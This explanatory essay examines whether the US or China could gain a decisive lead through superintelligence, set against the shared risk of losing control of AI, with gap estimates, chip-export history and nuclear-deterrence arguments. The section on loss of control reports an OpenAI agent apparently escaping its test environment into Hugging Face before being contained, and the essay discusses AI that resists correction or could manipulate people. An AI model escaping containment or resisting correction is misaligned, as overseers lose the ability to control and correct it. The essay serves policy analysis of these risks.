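# The US-China fear of a superintelligence power imbalance, and the case for joint rules on loss of control

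## What are superintelligence, loss of control and a power imbalance?

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI), and each has two reasons to worry about its future. The other country might be first to build a far more powerful kind of AI and use it to dominate. Someone in either country might also build a system that its makers cannot control, which would harm both countries and everyone else. Much of the argument over AI between Washington and Beijing is about how these two worries relate to each other.

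### The terms

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. An AGI could draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, both to an expert's standard, without anyone rebuilding it for each task.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. A chess program does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A system that did better science than any university and also negotiated better than any diplomat would be a candidate. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between such a system and a person could be as large as the gap between a person and a frog. No one has built one. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people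 at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have since become much earlier, and many people now expect it within a decade.

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. One model finds a better training method, and a model trained that way finds a better one still. Coding agents already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues consider arguably an early stage of this process. Sceptics doubt that progress would keep accelerating. The dispute matters to the US and China because a lead of a few months, which is modest if progress is steady, could be enormous in an intelligence explosion.

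A power imbalance exists when one state is so much stronger than another that it can coerce the weaker one. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. If one country's AI could locate all of a nuclear-armed rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the rival could no longer count on striking back after an attack and would have to bargain from a much weaker position. Specialists disagree about whether any AI could find them all.

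Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, mentions an incident that was at most a brief and partial loss of control. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The larger fear is of a system too capable to contain.

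A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a current example. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. Meanwhile, China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude. Each side can give a defensive reason for its actions. Xiao worries that the cycle could undermine the AI talks both governments have agreed to hold.

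During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House announced at the same time therefore covers AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. An official promise about "Super Intelligence" may have nothing to do with superintelligence in the older sense.

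### The two fears

Stated exactly, the first fear is that the rival will control a superintelligence. The second is that nobody will.

In a power imbalance, the superintelligence does what its owners want, and the danger comes from what they want. In a loss of control, it does not do what they want, and it hardly matters which country built it. Beijing would be threatened by an American superintelligence that obeys Washington, but also by an American or Chinese one that escapes its makers' control. The same is true for Washington with the countries reversed. Rendall and colleagues explain this in terms of international relations. States now live in anarchy, with no authority above them. A state with a decisive advantage could replace that with a hierarchy and put itself at the top, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top place itself.

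A step that eases one fear can worsen the other. For example, before releasing a powerful model, a company can spend weeks checking whether the model deceives its users, helps with attacks or resists correction. This testing lowers the risk of losing control, but it also uses up part of any lead the company has. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) guesses that US companies test more thoroughly than Chinese ones and that this could account for about a month of extra delay. The same analyst put the US lead in July 2026 at around five months. If both figures are right, a US government afraid of being overtaken could add about a fifth to its lead by telling its companies to skip the extra tests. Its rival would have the same reason to cut its own tests. Rendall and colleagues warn of this kind of "race to the bottom" on safety.

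Conversely, if a country holds a model back for six months of checks and its rival does not, the country becomes safer from its own system but more exposed to its rival's.

### How far apart the two countries are

The temptation to cut corners depends partly on how close the race is or looks. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the contest at the American frontier is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has many more contenders. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba make the models that most often appear near the top of the rankings, but ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others have model families of their own. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and even a food-delivery company, Meituan, released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on the model marketplace OpenRouter by the end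 of the month. The United States has far more money behind it. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index.

Some analysts measure the gap in time, as the number of months since the best US models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Each test has a difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50 percent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). A model's place on the index is the level of ability that best predicts all its test scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own set of tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills.

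Other analysts give the gap as a percentage difference in performance. Bloomberg Intelligence publishes such a figure and updates it over time. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg's summer figures. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported the autumn figure and Stanford's estimate.

| Source | Measure | Date | Chinese models behind by |
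|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | Its own test suite, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber tests, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Epoch's index, for Kimi K3 (preliminary score) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, for Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
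| China Daily | Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| ChinaTechNews | Bloomberg Intelligence | May and June 2026 | 9 percent, then 6 percent |
| China Daily | Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | About 3 percent |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows why the estimates differ. It beat the best US models at the time at building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found it well below the strongest US models at hacking. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed a US model that was seven months old. Agent work and short coding tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, so a model like K3 looks nearly level with US models there but several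 months behind on Epoch's broader scale.

It also matters whether developers can see the tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison from spring 2026, found that models anyone can download, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this pattern. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the model did worse in those tests than DeepSeek's own report had suggested.

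The percentages are harder to interpret. Most tests have a maximum score of 100, so the leaders' scores bunch together as they get close to it, and the last few points can represent the hardest problems. A 3 percent gap might therefore represent a few weeks of work or most of a year.

Some people think China has caught up with the US. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued this after K3 came out, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months. The broader tests from the first half of 2026 and from July point to a gap of roughly four to eight months, with a smaller one in everyday coding. Bloomberg's October figure suggests the gap has shrunk since.

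All of these figures compare models that the public can use. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, thinks the real gap may be widening, because US companies keep their strongest models to themselves while Chinese companies release most of theirs. A company may have a good safety reason to hold back a dangerous model, but doing so can add to the fear of a power imbalance, because outsiders cannot tell how far ahead the company is and a nervous rival may assume its lead is large.

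The time since the leader reached the rival's current level can also differ from the time the rival will need to catch up. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April 2026, until March 2027. That 11-month lag is about twice the backward-looking estimate for K3. The projection extends trend lines, so its uncertainty is large.

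### Chips and open weights

The clearest American advantage is in compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022 and still bans sales of the most advanced ones. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. In January 2026, the US government began to consider export applications case by case.

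US officials approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) still described deliveries as negligible, with both governments scrutinizing the trade. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. It stopped shipping them in November and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington and Beijing had negotiated the licensing arrangement, so chips are a bargaining matter as well as a technical one.

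Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries require extra licensing.

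Observers disagree somewhat about how much the shortage hurts Chinese developers. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies and favors tight controls, says compute is what holds them back. It says they have stayed close through loopholes in the controls and through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that US officials believe DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek admitted that it had too few chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. But Meituan trained its model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips. Domestic chips still slow Chinese developers down, because different makes use different software and engineers have to adapt their models to each.

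Scarce chips also give Chinese companies a reason to release their models openly. A company that lacks the chips to serve all its customers can publish a model's weights and let customers run it on their own hardware. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered only through its own interface in 2025, but open release is far more common in China than among the top US companies.

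Open weights affect the two fears differently. When Moonshot publishes a model, American companies can run and study it the same day, so the release gives Beijing little exclusive advantage. But Moonshot cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards. If someone later found a dangerous flaw, neither government could shut down every copy.

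## Could the first state to reach superintelligence dominate the other?

For most technologies, a lead of four to eight months would matter little. A country that fields a new tank half a year before its rival gains only a brief advantage. AI might be different because it can help design its own successor.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks how strong the feedback behind an intelligence explosion would be. If better AI models add enough to a company's research effort, progress keeps speeding up even without more chips; otherwise, the acceleration fades. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict feedback so strong that many years of progress at the current rate would take only months.

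The progress a country gains by automating AI research first is its lead time multiplied by how much automation speeds up research. If American companies automated theirs six months before Chinese companies did, and research then ran ten times faster, the Americans would make five years of ordinary progress before the Chinese companies automated theirs. If Chinese spies stole enough to cut the lead to one month, the American gain would fall to ten months of ordinary progress.

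| Lead over the rival | Gain if research runs twice as fast | Gain if research runs ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 80 months |

In this example, China stays six months behind once it automates its own research and runs it at the same speed, but six months of research now produces five years' worth of discoveries. If progress later slows for both countries because the easy discoveries have run out, China catches up. So the leader would have a period of unknown length in which to do something its rival could not undo.

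The leading state would also have to turn better AI into other kinds of power. One route is economic, through faster technological progress. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The leader could also use AI to design weapons and pick targets, or run huge numbers of AI hackers against its rival's networks, since an AI system can copy itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and writes that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

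In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote this claim and set out two conditions for it to be true. First, military capability would have to leap very suddenly, because a gradual rise would let other states start their own projects and keep up, and might also give them time to stop the leader by force. Second, the new AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument. The second is much harder to meet.

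### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The United States and China deter each other by keeping enough nuclear weapons safe to strike back after an attack, and a small number is enough. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing even one major city. An attacker would therefore need to stop nearly all of the other side's weapons. China's arsenal is much smaller than America's, so it can lose fewer weapons and still retaliate.

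Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI might break deterrence. It could find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry the surviving weapons, build a missile defence that nothing gets through, or attack the systems that relay launch orders. James Fearon, a political scientist, answers each argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organization RAND. He intends his answers to cover superintelligence as well as AGI.

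AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, but the attacker would have to destroy several submarines at the same time as road-mobile missiles, airborne bombers and weapons in buried stores. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and failures were independent, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent, at least one launcher would survive about one time in ten. Fearon adds that no one could rehearse such an attack, so even a very capable AI could not give its leaders reliable odds. The defender can also add decoys until the sensor problem is too hard for any computer. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could move into Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai.

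He thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the other country, much as drug gangs smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

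An attack on command systems would be quicker and quieter. AI might break into the network that carries launch orders, or into the weapons themselves. Fearon argues that cutting communications would work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. States can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and they can back up their encryption with printed tables of random codes. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, though he says nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case.

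Some of these countermeasures take years. Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and five years of progress in six months would matter most here. China could not build a new class of submarine in six months, but it could move its launchers more often, put out decoys and change its codes. The attacker would also be short of time, because it would have to build new sensors and missiles, not just design them. Even then, Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

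Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can know whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that people trying to work this out might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon had already objected to this way of arguing. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he writes, there is no sensible policy to discuss, and there is no sense in racing to get such powers because nobody could trust their own government with them. He prefers to look for limits, such as the fact that no AI can foresee the route of an attack if a general picks it by tossing a coin in a private room. Limits like this are convincing for an AI that has to work through sensors and missiles, but much less so for one that manipulates people.

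A country that keeps its deterrent can survive a very large gap in wealth and weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet the United States still can't safely invade it and hasn't persuaded it to give up its nuclear program. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war. That may be the weaker side if it cares more about the dispute.

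Fearon does accept that whoever first uses advanced AI on the battlefield might seize or hold disputed territory. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling US forces in the region. A lead could therefore settle the most dangerous dispute between the two countries even if it fell short of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Factories, chips and spies

Even if an AI has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people still have to build the production lines, train soldiers to use the drones, and settle disagreements over thousands of small decisions. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to the country that best uses AI to reorganize its defence industry, a task that depends on government and society as much as on AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) makes a similar case about the economy, comparing the competition to a marathon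 to spread AI widely rather than a sprint to invent AGI. If this is right, China, the world's largest manufacturer, could do well even if it reaches superintelligence second.

The tenfold speed-up is open to doubt, because speeding up one part of research does not speed up the rest. Suppose coding makes up half of research and AI multiplies code output by eight. Under the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula, total research output then grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. To reach ten times through coding alone, AI would have to multiply code output by 100. It could get there sooner by also taking over other work, such as choosing which experiments to run.

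Experiments require chips as well as ideas, and Davidson finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. That would weaken the case for a sudden leap, but the cap would probably limit China first, since China has fewer chips.

Rendall and colleagues, however, cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work. He expected other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by compute. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it would get roughly a tenth of the automated researchers. The ten-month gain in the example therefore assumes that the thief has enough compute to use what it stole.

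### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, also in the RAND volume, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, because each side assumes the worst. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open path would shorten the period of uncertainty before AGI. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so fewer crises would result from misreadings.

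Kreps's argument is about the risk of war and does not rule out a decisive lead. It also depends on openness, since she assumes that governments and rival companies can follow progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of training, even if the details stay secret. She admits that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, which would leave much more time to build trust than many experts now expect.

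Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies in a close race cut corners on safety and security. The two views are partly compatible. Fast progress might calm a rival if everyone can see it, but secret progress would make the rival fear sudden defeat and give it very little warning.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The best measurement of AI-driven research so far suggests a roughly twofold speed-up, well short of tenfold. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9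 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but calls this substantially uncertain.

In the example above, research at twice the usual speed turns a six-month lead into twelve months of ordinary progress. That would be a serious advantage, but it is hard to see how a year's progress would disarm a nuclear power.

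The estimate also depends heavily on the method and the models included. Other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The tests mostly cover tasks with clear answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon be able to, and METR found no bottleneck likely to hold progress back over the next year.

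Whether the speed-up will keep growing matters more than its present size. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, and now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before but far from inevitable. The findings count against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labor barely helps unless compute grows faster, because Anthropic sped up without that faster growth. But they give little evidence about whether progress will hit a cap at several times today's pace.

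The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a more deflating explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so they may have got the same boost later. Epoch AI also linked the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which improved two to three times faster than other models on three of its four measures but showed no acceleration on the fourth. If nostalgebraist is right, this was a one-time gain available to any company, including a Chinese one, and it would not keep widening the leader's advantage.

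METR studied a single American company, so its figures cannot show whether the United States is pulling away from China. A capability lead widens if the leader's research speeds up earlier or more than the follower's. Chinese companies also have capable coding agents, and no one has published a comparable study of how much those agents speed up their research.

Beijing could not have learned much from the report about how the acceleration works, either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's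 public risk report had understated the acceleration. So far, the world has the speed Kreps wanted without much of the openness. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason for the redactions, but they also show that it thinks knowledge alone could help a rival catch up.

Data from OpenAI may show a much more sudden change. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each one predicts text before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Taken alone, this jump would support the idea that one company can leap ahead within months.

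But a model that predicts text better may not perform tasks better to the same degree. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader measures of capability, including Epoch's index, do not show the same break, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. The note's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

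The cause of the jump may be fairly ordinary, too. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the leading explanation. A rival would still have reason to worry, because if a company can store up two years of advances and release them together, its public models are a poor guide to how far ahead it will soon be.

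### What a smaller lead could bring

A company could give its government an edge even without superintelligence. Suppose a company testing an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in cryptography that protects much of the internet, and told only its own government. That government could protect its own networks first and could, in principle, use the weakness against others. The rival government would have to consider that possibility whatever the first government intended.

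Breaking weak cryptography would be far from enough to disarm a nuclear power. The printed codes and disconnected networks that Fearon describes would still help to protect nuclear command systems. The advantage might also be brief. If the rival's companies were four to eight months behind, one of them could make the same discovery while many organizations were still replacing the weak cryptography.

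## Do Washington and Beijing each fear the other getting there first?

The fear of coming second is much easier to document in Washington than in Beijing. American officials have said for years that China must not win the AI race, though they disagree about what winning would mean. Chinese officials seldom describe AI as a race to superintelligence, and when they criticize American policy, they mostly object to export controls and sanctions.

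### What Americans want to win

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made the plainest official call for a race in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every area of thought and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts a project ahead of other orders. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but its recommendations are not binding.

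In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, did not think he needed much evidence. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. When the interviewer asked about the danger of humans losing control, Kuiken did not say whether anyone could control AGI. He replied that there were risks to confront along the way, but that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

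The worry predates the commission. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It quotes Axios reporters who had spoken privately with Biden's senior officials and concluded that the whole policy aimed to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". Members of both parties in Congress talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Democrat Chuck Schumer warning in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead", and Republican Ted Cruz arguing that America should beat China through innovation and avoid European-style regulation.

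Donald Trump continued to treat AI as a race but changed the goal. At the start of *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House says that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. On the plan's web page, it adds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". This goal is closer to winning market share than to building superintelligence first. The United States could achieve it by selling the most chips and models, even if a rival had a slightly better model in a laboratory.

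Trump has been less specific. On July 23, 2026, while confirming that he and Xi Jinping would discuss AI in September, he called it "probably the biggest thing anybody's ever seen" and added, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," according to Asia Times (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote a shorter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These remarks are direct evidence that Trump thinks coming second would be bad, but they do not establish that he expects superintelligence or fears a Chinese one.

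Some of Trump's advisers do not fear China building superintelligence first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips to China makes sense because Chinese developers would then depend on American hardware. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agrees. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chip sales because he thinks China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

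This disagreement makes American behavior hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues treat the repeated loosening of chip controls, including permission to sell the H200, as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing. Amodei would presumably agree, but Sacks could see the same sales as a way of winning the race.

Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about a race. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete, according to a New Yorker report retold by Transformer. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its arguments for faster data center construction and looser copyright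 rules. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

Altman and Amodei both argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They could believe this sincerely even if their companies profit from it. But in 2017 Amodei warned that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He may have since decided that a race was coming anyway and that losing it would be worse.

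By late 2026, much of the worry in Congress was about Chinese products already in use. Americans can fear dependence on Chinese software without believing in superintelligence. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares Chinese open-weight models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American carriers bought and later had to remove at great cost. Kuiken's commission has also widened its interests. In August he told reporters that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (观察者网, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has one chapter on Chinese data and another on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, "from wafer to weights".

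### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese leaders want to lead in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China began with that plan. But the official texts since then are mostly about using AI.

In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making circle. The official headline, as translated in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, urged officials to be "self-reliant" and "strongly oriented toward applications", and to develop AI in an orderly way. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI blueprint, is a plan for spreading AI through industry. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems, and the words AGI and superintelligence do not appear in it. In the People's Daily, the National Development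 and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, compared AI to the "steam engine, electricity and the internet".

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, comes closer to the American vocabulary, with the government promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and uncommitted. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese official may mean a tool that works in many industries, while an American reader imagines a machine that outthinks everyone. Still, the earlier AI+ plan had no such line, and the Five-Year Plan is a high-level document.

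Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety. According to Xiao, Xi called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and said that people must always control it. That is at least a different emphasis from Trump's remark about winning, made the same month.

Such texts could reflect three different fears. The first is that the United States will build a superintelligence and use it to dominate China. The second is technological containment, in which Washington denies China the chips and know-how it needs to develop. The third is economic backwardness, which China could suffer even if no one ever built a superintelligence and Washington lifted every control.

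The fear of backwardness has the longest history. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a long tradition of treating science as a means of development and state-building. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, gave an economic version of this view in June 2026. "China's greatest advantage was never about building the largest model," he said, pointing to its factories and cost-conscious business owners. He thinks the people who install AI in factories, connect the data and retrain the workers will make more money than the people who build the models.

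Chinese officials and commentators also voice fear of containment. A July 2026 commentary in the party-owned Global Times, quoted by Asia Times, argued that Washington no longer expects to knock China out and is trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao. The columnist Chen Xia named access to technology and looser export controls as the issues that "China truly cares about" in the AI talks. Chen is not an official, but the ministry's complaints are consistent with that claim.

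Evidence of the first fear is thin. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that officials in Beijing certainly knew the theory of a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. This is his own inference, and he named no official who had said so.

| Possible fear in Beijing | What it would lead the government to do | What outsiders can see |
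|---|---|---|
| The US will dominate with superintelligence | Make AGI a national priority, pool chips in one project, keep the best models secret | One cautious line in the Five-Year Plan; no sign of pooled chips; most leading models still open |
| The US will cut China off from technology | Build domestic chips, retaliate, press for looser controls | A drive for self-reliance; curbs on critical mineral exports; protests against sanctions |
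| China will fall behind economically | Spread AI through factories and services | The AI+ Initiative; measures to supply companies with computing power and data |

The three fears can lead to the same action. An official who expected an American superintelligence would want China to make its own advanced chips, and so would an official who only wanted to keep factories running during an embargo. A new chip plant is therefore weak evidence of which fear prompted it.

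### The company heads and the scientists

Leading Chinese developers talk about AGI more freely than their government does. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have said they want to build it. Xiao writes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI in public, emphasizing long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. So at least some Chinese companies share the stated goal of OpenAI and Anthropic.

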